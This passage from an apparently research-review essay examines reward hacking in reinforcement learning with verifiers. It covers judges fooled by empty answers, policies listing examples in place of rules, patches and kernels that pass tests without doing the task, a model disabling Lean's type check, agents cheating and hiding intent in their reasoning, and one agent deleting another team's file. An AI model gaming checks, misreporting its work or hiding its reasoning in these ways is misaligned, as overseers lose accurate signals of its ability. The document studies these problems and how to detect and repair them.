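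Removing the question from the prompt helped greatly in mathematics, where the 72B model's acceptance rate on GSM8K fell from 88% to zero. When shown the question, a capable judge may solve the problem itself, see that the reference answer is right, and overlook that the policy's answer is empty. On the two sets of general reasoning questions, the rate fell from 51% to 5% on one but only from 62% to 50% on the other. For these sets, a judge often needs to see the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

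Both studies also offer evidence on whether a judge should write out its reasoning. xVerify outputs only a verdict, and Huang and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a fake answer more to disrupt. If that were the full explanation, I would expect verdict-only judges to do well in the other study, but they don't.

 

Zhao and colleagues told the general-purpose judges to output only YES or NO, and the 72B model still accepted two thirds of the empty answers. When they let it reason and took a majority vote over five attempts, its acceptance rate fell to 51%, but the same change raised the 7B model's rate from 13% to 40%. xVerify's resistance may therefore come more from its training on about 190,000 verification examples than from its output format. Nobody has separated these two effects. Huang and colleagues also did not train a policy against xVerify.

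The last two rows of the table concern a repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini begin a solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary verification examples and fine-tuned the 7B model on the lot. None of the ten test phrases was in the training data, so the near-zero rates reflect some generalisation. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the ordinary examples, however, which had already brought the average from 12.6% down to 1.1%. (The trained judges also used a different prompt, which may account for part of that drop.)

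*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) later tested the repaired judge against a large pool of new strings and found that at least one fooled it on 2% to 10% of questions. However, similar retraining of another judge prevented every collapse seen in reinforcement learning with that judge's original version.

### Does a better judge train a better policy?

Plesner and colleagues tested whether a judge that agrees more closely with frontier models trains a better policy. They screened 52 models as rubric judges and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 provided the reference verdicts and also graded the trained policies.

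The table shows some of the results for the 8B policy on medical tasks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Training judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
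| Grok 4.20 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| No training | | | | 0.33 |

Grok 4.20 agreed with the frontier models less than GPT oss 20B did, but it trained a much better policy. Gemma 4 26B did almost as well as Grok and cost about 45 cents per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma came within 1 point of the best on average. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy lost 2.7 points on average. The loss was 6.2 points on the full set of medical tasks, where this choice achieved less than half of the available improvement.

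The results for the two Qwen judges are the most puzzling. Their precision and recall are nearly identical, yet the policy trained with one improved and the policy trained with the other collapsed. On the harder medical tasks, the 8B judge had an F1 of 0.76, but its policy scored 0.08, half its score before training. Self-preference may not explain this, even though Qwen3 8B was grading a copy of itself, because the same judge also lowered the 4B and 1.7B policies' scores on the full set, from 0.38 to 0.13 and from 0.29 to 0.11. Plesner and colleagues leave the cause unresolved.

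Accuracy did matter when it was very low. LFM2 24B agreed with the frontier models little better than chance, and the answers of the 1.7B policy trained with it shrank from about 800 tokens to about one.

This is good evidence that a developer can't pick the best judge from an agreement score, but weaker evidence that cheap judges are safe. Plesner and colleagues ran no dedicated test for reward hacking and did not train a policy with a frontier judge, so we don't know how much better that policy would have been. The frontier models graded the policies on the same kind of rubrics used in training, so they would miss whatever the rubrics leave out. Such omissions were the larger problem in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. On the legal and financial tasks, answers grew to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every judge. Without controlled repeats, gaps of a point or two could be chance.

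### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

A reward model can also be perfectly accurate and still be a poor one to train on. Accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, but the policy learns from the gaps between their scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that small gaps make learning slow.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four answers:

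| True quality | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The first model ranks all six pairs correctly, and the second gets one pair wrong. But the variance of the second model's scores is about 1,000 times as large. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to:

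variance^(−1/3)

With a variance 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. Multiplying all of the first model's scores by a constant would fix the toy example, so they put every reward model on a common scale before running their experiments. They then shrank the gaps between the true reward's scores for typical answers without changing any rankings. A 2.8B-parameter policy improved much more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward than with learned reward models that ranked only about two thirds of its outputs correctly. Early in training, one learned reward model even raised true quality faster than the true reward did.

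That lead did not last. With longer training on a learned reward, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall. Razin and colleagues say that accurate reward models are usually less prone to hacking. A short experiment can therefore favour a reward model whose flaws would appear with longer training.

Their result probably explains little of the ranking that Plesner and colleagues found, because GRPO magnifies small gaps between scores. But when scores are tied, there is no gap to magnify, even if the scores are correct.

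### Measuring a verifier against the true reward

All these studies judge correctness against a model or a benchmark. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a task where a program can compute the true reward of every output. An access system allows or blocks an AI agent's request, such as one to send an email, based on ten facts about it, including the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. The policy, a 4B model, has to explain the decision in a few sentences. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can check them all and find the smallest sets of facts that settle each decision.

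The true reward is the F1 of the facts that the explanation cites. In one of the logged explanations, the policy cited eight facts, of which three mattered:

precision = 3/8 = 0.375, recall = 3/3 = 1

F1 = 2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) ≈ 0.55

The verifier in that run checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. They were, so it gave the explanation the full score of 1.00. Dropping the five irrelevant facts would have raised the true reward from 0.55 to 1 and left the verifier's score unchanged. Dropping a relevant fact would have lowered the verifier's score. A policy that can't reliably tell which facts matter therefore scores best under this verifier by citing nearly all the facts.

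Before training anything, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher. A tie counts as half an error. For this test, they wrote explanations of known quality, including precise ones, padded ones and ones that cited nothing, and compared them in pairs.

Three explanations, one precise, one padded and one that cites nothing, form three pairs. The verifier above gives the precise and padded explanations the same score, which counts as half an error, and ranks the other two pairs correctly, so its selection error is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. A verifier that checks only whether the explanation states the right decision scores all three the same, so its selection error is 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

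They then trained the policy for 150 steps with each verifier. True quality started at 0.731. Two figures in the last column come from two runs:

| What the reward checks | Selection error | Average bias | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact measure | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Whether the cited facts settle the decision | 0.209 | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Whether the facts that matter are cited | 0.193 | Too high | 0.692 |
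| Only whether the decision is right | 0.453 | Too high | 0.714 |
| The exact measure, with 5% random noise | 0.080 | Too low | 0.821 |
| The same, with 15% noise | 0.192 | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The same, with 30% noise | 0.351 | Too low | 0.641 |
| The exact measure, with one access rule missing | 0.066 | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| The exact measure, but a language model identifies the cited facts | 0.090 | Too low | 0.865 |

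In the first run with the verifier that ignores padding, the reported score ended at 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. The policy cited more facts without using more words, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed the decline. The check on the decision alone failed because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the scores tied and the policy learned nothing.

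Random noise on each cited fact weakened learning. At 15% per fact, the noise corrupts at least one fact in 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, of explanations that cite ten facts. This may explain the apparent conflict with earlier work by Plesner and two co-authors, who found that flipping up to 20% of test verdicts on programs lowered performance by only about 1 point.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that overrating does 2.3 times as much damage as underrating for the same amount of misranking. But in the table, the check for facts that matter and the 15% noise have almost the same selection error, and the noise left true quality slightly lower. The factor of 2.3 appears only after adjusting for the many steps in which the overrating verifiers gave tied scores and so provided no training signal. The two kinds of error do differ in how much warning a developer gets, because the reported score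 was lower than true quality under noise but near-perfect with the overrating verifiers.

The size of the damage is uncertain too. When the team repeated the padding experiment with other software, models and settings, true quality fell in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22. They tested several explanations, and none accounted for the difference.

The harmless language model judge provides only limited evidence, because it was tested in a single run and its task was much easier than deciding whether a proof is valid. It only had to identify which facts an explanation cited, and a program then computed the score.

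### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from what each accuracy test contained. Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall on answers from ordinary models, so their test lacked outputs such as a bracket in reply to a mathematics problem. Selection error predicted damage better, and its test included padded explanations like those the policy later learned to write. A verifier's accuracy helps predict exploitation to the extent that the test includes outputs the policy might learn to produce.

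The direction of a verifier's error also matters, since only accepting a wrong answer rewards a mistake the policy can repeat. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which randomly rejecting right answers did more damage than randomly accepting wrong ones. Random acceptance doesn't favour any particular kind of wrong answer, so the policy has no trick to learn. They also cite work by Egashira and colleagues, who planted systematic errors in an arithmetic verifier and saw effects ranging from slower learning to collapse, with no clear relation to the overall error rate.

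An error that the verifier would accept does no harm if the policy never produces it, but the policy is more likely to produce it at least once when the verifier scores more answers. Suppose the starting policy writes an exploit once in 100,000 answers. A test set of 8,000 answers, the size that Huang and colleagues used, would have about an 8% chance of containing it. The runs by Arunkumar and colleagues scored about 1,200 explanations each, so each would have about a 1% chance. A medical run by Plesner and colleagues scored about 96,000 answers, which raises the chance to about 62%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training scored 5.3 million answers, so the exploit would appear about 53 times even if training never made it more common.

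Training makes exploits more common, especially on problems the policy can't solve. GRPO reinforces an exploit most strongly when it is the only answer in its group to pass, and doesn't reinforce it when the other answers are all correct. That would help explain why the weak policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on competition problems stopped doing mathematics so quickly. Some exploits need skill, however. In one of the repeat experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, the verifier that ignores padding barely harmed a weak starting policy but clearly harmed a better-trained version of the same model.

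For the same reason, whether exploitation is observed depends on how long training runs. The fine-tuned verifier in the study by Huang and colleagues appeared to work for 450 iterations, so a developer who stopped at 400 would have reported a success. Plesner and colleagues trained for only about 100 steps on medical tasks and about 50 on the others, so the cheap judges they found sufficient could still fail with longer training.

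A more accurate verifier is usually a better reward for a short training run, and a very inaccurate one can ruin training. In a long run, a verifier's average accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts whether the policy will find an exploit. The direction of the verifier's errors, whether the policy can reach them, and the length of training matter more, though the evidence for this comes mostly from experiments with small policies and few repeats.

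### An experiment that could settle it

None of the four studies varied the verifier's accuracy separately from the type of error it makes. A decisive experiment would vary them separately on problems where an exact check, such as Lean or a reliable answer key, can score every output without influencing training.

Researchers could build learned verifiers at three levels of accuracy on ordinary answers, say 80%, 90% and 95%. At each level, one version would make its errors at random, and another would make the same number of errors but concentrate them on a recognisable type of wrong answer. They would vary how often the starting policy writes that type, from one answer in a hundred to one in a million. They would then train the same policy against each verifier for millions of answers, repeat each run several times, and record when the reward and true correctness diverge.

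If that point came later with every increase in accuracy, whatever the type of error, developers should just build more accurate verifiers. If it depended mainly on the type of error and how often the policy encounters it, a 95% accurate verifier with one flaw the policy can reach would fail before an 80% accurate one with scattered errors. Developers would then do better to search for exploits than to raise average accuracy.

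## Whether checks by program are exploited too, and whether training reveals it

Most of the exploits described so far worked against learned verifiers, such as the judge that accepted a single bracket. If policies exploit programs in the same way, the problem isn't limited to learned scores, and replacing a reward model with a program only changes which errors the policy finds. The Dafny policy that earned full marks by always returning 0 suggests that policies do exploit programs, but Tan examined only five tasks.

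### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles in which some trains go east and others go west. Each puzzle lists facts about the trains' cars, and the model has to write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A program applies the rule to the listed trains and checks that it predicts every direction correctly.

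A model can pass this check without finding any rule, by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. Some answers disguised the list as a rule that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars identified by number.

To expose these answers, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car, left the colours and other properties alone, and applied the same answer again. A real rule still works, but a list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist. They tested models on 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty:

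| Model | Hardest 250: solved with a real rule | Hardest 250: passed by listing | All 1,000: passed by listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 |
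| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Without the renaming check, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% on the hardest puzzles and GPT-5 about 50%, so the weakest GPT-5 model would have looked like the best.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. Only such models used it, but the classification of OpenAI's models is based on a presumption about how the company trained them. Two RLVR-trained OLMo models also never used the shortcut. The two 32B OLMo models make a better comparison, because OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training as OLMo-3, but for longer. OLMo-3.1 used the shortcut 13 times, while OLMo-3 never did.

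A training experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7B OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the renaming check. In the first run, the reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score under renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second run showed almost no gap. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and one small model, but it shows that a policy can learn to avoid the task even when its reward comes from an exact program with no learned parts.

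### Tests that wrong programs pass

One extra check closed the loophole in the train puzzles, but test suites for code tend to have many smaller gaps, which differ from task to task.

In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to write GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of machine learning on graphics processors. The model receives a function written with PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and must rewrite it as a fast kernel in the Triton language. The usual check runs both versions on a few random inputs and compares the outputs. A model can pass this check with a Triton kernel that only copies data if its code still calls PyTorch to multiply the matrices, because PyTorch then computes the correct output.

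Woo and colleagues found that two earlier models did this more often than the base models they came from. Reinforcement learning can't fully explain this, because one of the two, KernelLLM, was trained only to imitate examples. The reward that Woo and colleagues use is zero unless the code also passes a rule-based search for real kernels and forbidden PyTorch calls, and a language model agrees that the kernel performs the computation. Violations fell sharply, but the reward again depends partly on a learned judge. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes how earlier researchers made similar repairs for instructions that a program can check, by adding a preference reward model or a language model that checks the intent.

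SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and a project's own tests decide whether a model's patch has fixed the bug. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude models to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug, then ran each successful patch beside the project's real fix on further inputs. The first version of the paper reported that 28.6% of 49 tasks accept a wrong patch. But on three of those 14 tasks the only patches that passed were the real fix, which the attacking model had reproduced, so Rajan lowered the figure to 22.4%. A stronger attacker raised it again:

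| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch unlike the real fix | Tasks where it differs on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs from the real fix only on some other input may be a valid alternative. The 49 tasks also come from just two projects.

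An attack shows what the tests would accept, but not what a policy writes when nobody asks it to cheat. Rajan examined 873 patches from a coding agent's training data, all of which had passed their tests. About 19% behaved differently from the real fix on a case in the bug report. Language models reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One patch skipped the path that the test checks, and another checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. The same kind of review found wrong fixes in 2.3% of a sample from a newer NVIDIA dataset and in 0.9% of passing patches from leading models on the DeepSWE benchmark. No person checked these verdicts, and the methods miss some errors, but wrong fixes seem much rarer than opportunities to pass the tests with one.

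Proof checkers are harder to exploit, but it is still possible. On one task in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark for agents that work at the command line, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got a false pass from Lean. After reading the verifier's code, the model defined a custom tactic (a small program that builds proofs) that disabled the type check in Lean's kernel.

### Valid form and right content

A schema checks only the form of an output. Adding a rule that an invoice's items must sum to its total still does not compare the values with the document. If the items on a scanned invoice add up to 1420 and the model misreads the total as 1240, it can pass both checks by lowering one price by 180.

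Published graders have gaps of this kind. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of 146 tasks from τ²-bench, which grades agents partly by comparing the final state of a database with the expected one. On 33 tasks, the grader accepted a near miss, though it rejected an agent that did nothing. On 24 others, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. *Veritas* also reports a gene-list grader that calculated precision over the true genes only, so adding false genes did not lower the score.

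Rajan took the correct outputs of 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways and ran them through the official graders. Thirty-five of the graders accepted no clearly wrong output. One of the others checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, and gave full marks to tables whose key entries were all "not a number".

### Paying for a verdict that no test can confirm

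Tests have another weakness when the policy is itself a verifier. Passing them doesn't prove that a program has no bugs, though a failing input does prove that it has one.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to say whether a Python function is correct. The verdict "buggy" earned a reward r if the model also gave an input on which the function really fails. The verdict "correct" earned a reward b without any check, so each buggy function stood for one whose bug the tests would miss. On such a function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model's counterexamples work with probability c, an honest attempt pays c · r on average. To a first approximation, honesty therefore survives when:

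c · r / b > 1

Before training, one model's counterexamples worked 73.5% of the time. With equal rewards, its honest attempts would earn 0.735 for every 1 earned by bluffing, so the reward for a counterexample has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for bluffing. Honesty did not collapse in any run above this threshold. It also survived in some runs slightly below it, because the model got better at finding counterexamples before bluffing took over. Rewarding counterexamples too heavily causes the opposite error. When the ratio was 3, two code models accepted only about half of the correct programs as correct.

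This is a worst case, because a real reward function would run some tests before giving credit for "correct". But the incentive is the same for any bug those tests miss.

### When accepted errors take over

A wrong program that passes does little damage if it stays rare. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the conditions under which training makes accepted errors more common. They assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer, although rule-based checkers often reject correct answers.

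Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of answers that are correct is then p(1 − q). Suppose training changes the two like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers, p | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Wrong share of accepted answers, q | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Accepted errors, pq | 0.05 | 0.18 |
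| Correct answers, p(1 − q) | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The reward has risen by a fifth, and the policy has become worse at the task. At any moment in training, correctness falls while the reward rises if:

p · (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) · (growth rate of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers pass. At the start of the example, q has to grow more than 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as fast as p, and it grows twice as fast.

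Whether q grows at all depends on how an update that favours one kind of answer affects the others. For each kind, let s be the average direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make such answers more likely. With G for correct answers, H for accepted errors and N for rejected answers, q grows exactly when:

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage and the second hack bias. Leakage is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more, and negative when those changes hold accepted errors back. Hack bias is never negative, and it grows with q because accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to how common they already are.

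If the leakage is −0.2 and the squared distance in the second term is 1, q shrinks when it is below 0.2 and grows when it is above 0.2. The same verifier could therefore be safe for one starting policy and harmful for another. In a simulation with a simple policy, correctness improved when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5.

### What the training record cannot reveal

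Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't detect this shift from the training logs alone, even if the logs contain every prompt, answer, reward, probability and gradient.

The same verifier could accept only correct answers in one world and some wrong answers in another. It would give the same rewards in both, so training would make the same updates and produce the same logs, apart from chance. An alarm that depends only on the logs would therefore go off equally often in both worlds.

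Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't show which ones. The same logs could occur whether a given accepted answer is right or wrong, so a method that uses only the logs must be wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases. By a similar argument, no adjustment based only on the logs, including a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of correct answers.

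The proof is less discouraging than it sounds, because it allows any division of accepted answers into right and wrong, however odd, and by design leaves out knowledge of the task. Someone who knows the task can open the log of the train experiment, find a list of train numbers, and see that it isn't a rule. A sudden jump in reward, like the one Huang and colleagues saw when their policy began to write brackets, is also a useful clue, because developers have some idea of how fast real ability grows. A slow rise in accepted errors would not look suspicious, though.

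### Auditing some of the accepted answers

To reliably reduce the number of wrong answers a verifier accepts, a developer needs information about correctness from outside the verifier. Moya and colleagues get it from audits, which show whether particular accepted answers are correct.

Their method lowers the probability of answers that failed an audit. By itself, this can also make correct answers less likely, because both kinds depend on the same parameters. The method therefore removes the part of the correction that would change how fast total acceptance grows. Any probability the correction takes from accepted wrong answers then goes to correct ones.

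Under further assumptions, they prove that in the long run q stays below:

D / (4λκ)

Here D is the strongest pressure towards errors during training, λ is the strength of the correction, and κ measures how much of the correction's effect on errors remains after the removal step. With D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, at most 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. The guarantee requires audits to cover every accepted error that the policy might write. This is unrealistic, so the experiments with partial audits matter more.

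The researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but was otherwise wrong, so copying it earned the full reward. After ordinary training with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted answer in training, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

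This result is promising, but the problem was easy. The prompt gave the model the exploit, and 30% of the examples it had first been trained to imitate used it, so audits found plenty of errors to correct. They would find far fewer if the exploit were rare. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers also requires many audits in a large training run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training scored 5.3 million answers, and if half had passed, auditing a quarter of those would have meant more than 660,000 audits. Another program would have to do that many, such as a slower and stricter set of tests.

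### Runs in which exploitation barely grew

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of errors that the verifier accepts in RLVR. In the first, training is robust to these errors and any hacking comes from the base model, while in the second, training amplifies hacking. Helff and colleagues' experiment supports the second, but two other studies support the first.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce reward hacking on purpose. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, ranging from inserting a particular comment to altering the inputs from which the grader computes its expected answers. A second, secure verifier checked whether each program really worked. In many variations of reinforcement learning, 8B and 14B Qwen 3 models learned to use the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to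 look for loopholes. Many of the apparent hacks were real attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

The group then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 loopholes and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in less than 5%. A null result with one model family may therefore not apply to another.

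Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made the most direct comparison of weak and strong tests. Zhang trained models of 1B to 1.5B parameters on 250 short Python tasks. The reward came from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, in some runs and from about 100 automatically generated tests per task in the others. After 400 steps, the main model scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks when it had trained with the larger test suite.

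The original tests rewarded some wrong programs. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases in the main model's runs where a program passed the original tests but failed the larger suite, and confirmed that the program was wrong in nearly half of them. These errors inflated the reward by about 8 points, but they didn't become more common during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

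The type of error may explain why Helff and colleagues saw rapid growth and Zhang saw none. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so a policy that learns it once can use it everywhere. Zhang's models mostly made different mistakes on different tasks, so learning to repeat a bug in one program doesn't help with the next. The small scale of Zhang's experiments could also explain the absence of growth. The data fit both explanations, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

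### What a low rate of cheating can hide

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan reported that some of the newest models rarely cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

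Such large differences suggest that developers can do a great deal about cheating. They don't show that models cheat less than they used to, because Gray Swan compared current models with one another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. The rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese-language article, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than any of these models, but the tasks were different, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into a trend.

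Gray Swan also measures cheating, which is narrower than accepted errors. It counts actions such as tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. A patch written in good faith but with a bug that the tests miss would not count, although in training it earns the same reward as a correct one.

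A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from OpenAI's o3 training run followed what developers want or what the grader rewards. Both normally lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by fine-tuning two copies of each model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other's, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

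| Point in o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later model's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. These models had no safety training, and the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Still, the results weaken the evidence from tests for cheating, since a model that does whatever graders reward will also pass a test it recognises. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated their contrast between grader and user as a test.

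Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for detecting reward hacking. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* that when training penalised a model for reasoning openly about reward hacking, the model kept hacking but learned to hide its intentions. To anyone who counted only the openly discussed hacks, hacking would have appeared to decline. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against putting strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

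### Finding and repairing a program's errors

Programs keep one real advantage over learned verifiers, which is that developers can inspect, reproduce and patch their errors.

Verifiers can be inspected before training starts. *Veritas* audits a grader by reading its source code and listing the conditions under which it accepts an answer, and counts a defect only after a wrong answer has passed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing code and JSON tool-call verifiers, which means feeding them large numbers of odd outputs to see what they accept. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and noted which ones passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This check took little compute and predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. It would not have found an exploit that the untrained model never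 wrote.

A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. This consistently rewards the policy for writing that program, but it also lets a developer confirm the error and check that a repair has worked. A learned judge's mistake can be just as repeatable when its settings are fixed, but nobody can read the judge's parameters to find out what else it would accept.

Fixing the checks is effective but takes work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a team that repaired or removed 480 of a coding benchmark's 731 tasks, which, according to Rajan, took 404 engineer-hours. The team also cut off network access, because a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those results held up once GitHub was blocked. After these fixes, Rajan's attacks still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

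New tests can also reject correct answers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a team that strengthened the tests for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then found that the new tests for 53 of them required details of one particular solution. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 62% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the real fix. A language model that judged whether the tests blocked the exploits was wrong in about half of the cases Rajan could check by running the code.

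These repairs are dependable because they are checked by running the code. Rajan kept a new test only if the real fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it, and found such a test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set. Adding a test leaves the rest of the suite unchanged, whereas retraining a learned verifier can change its verdicts on any input. For example, fine-tuning made Huang and colleagues' verifier harder to fool with gibberish but easier to fool with false assurances.
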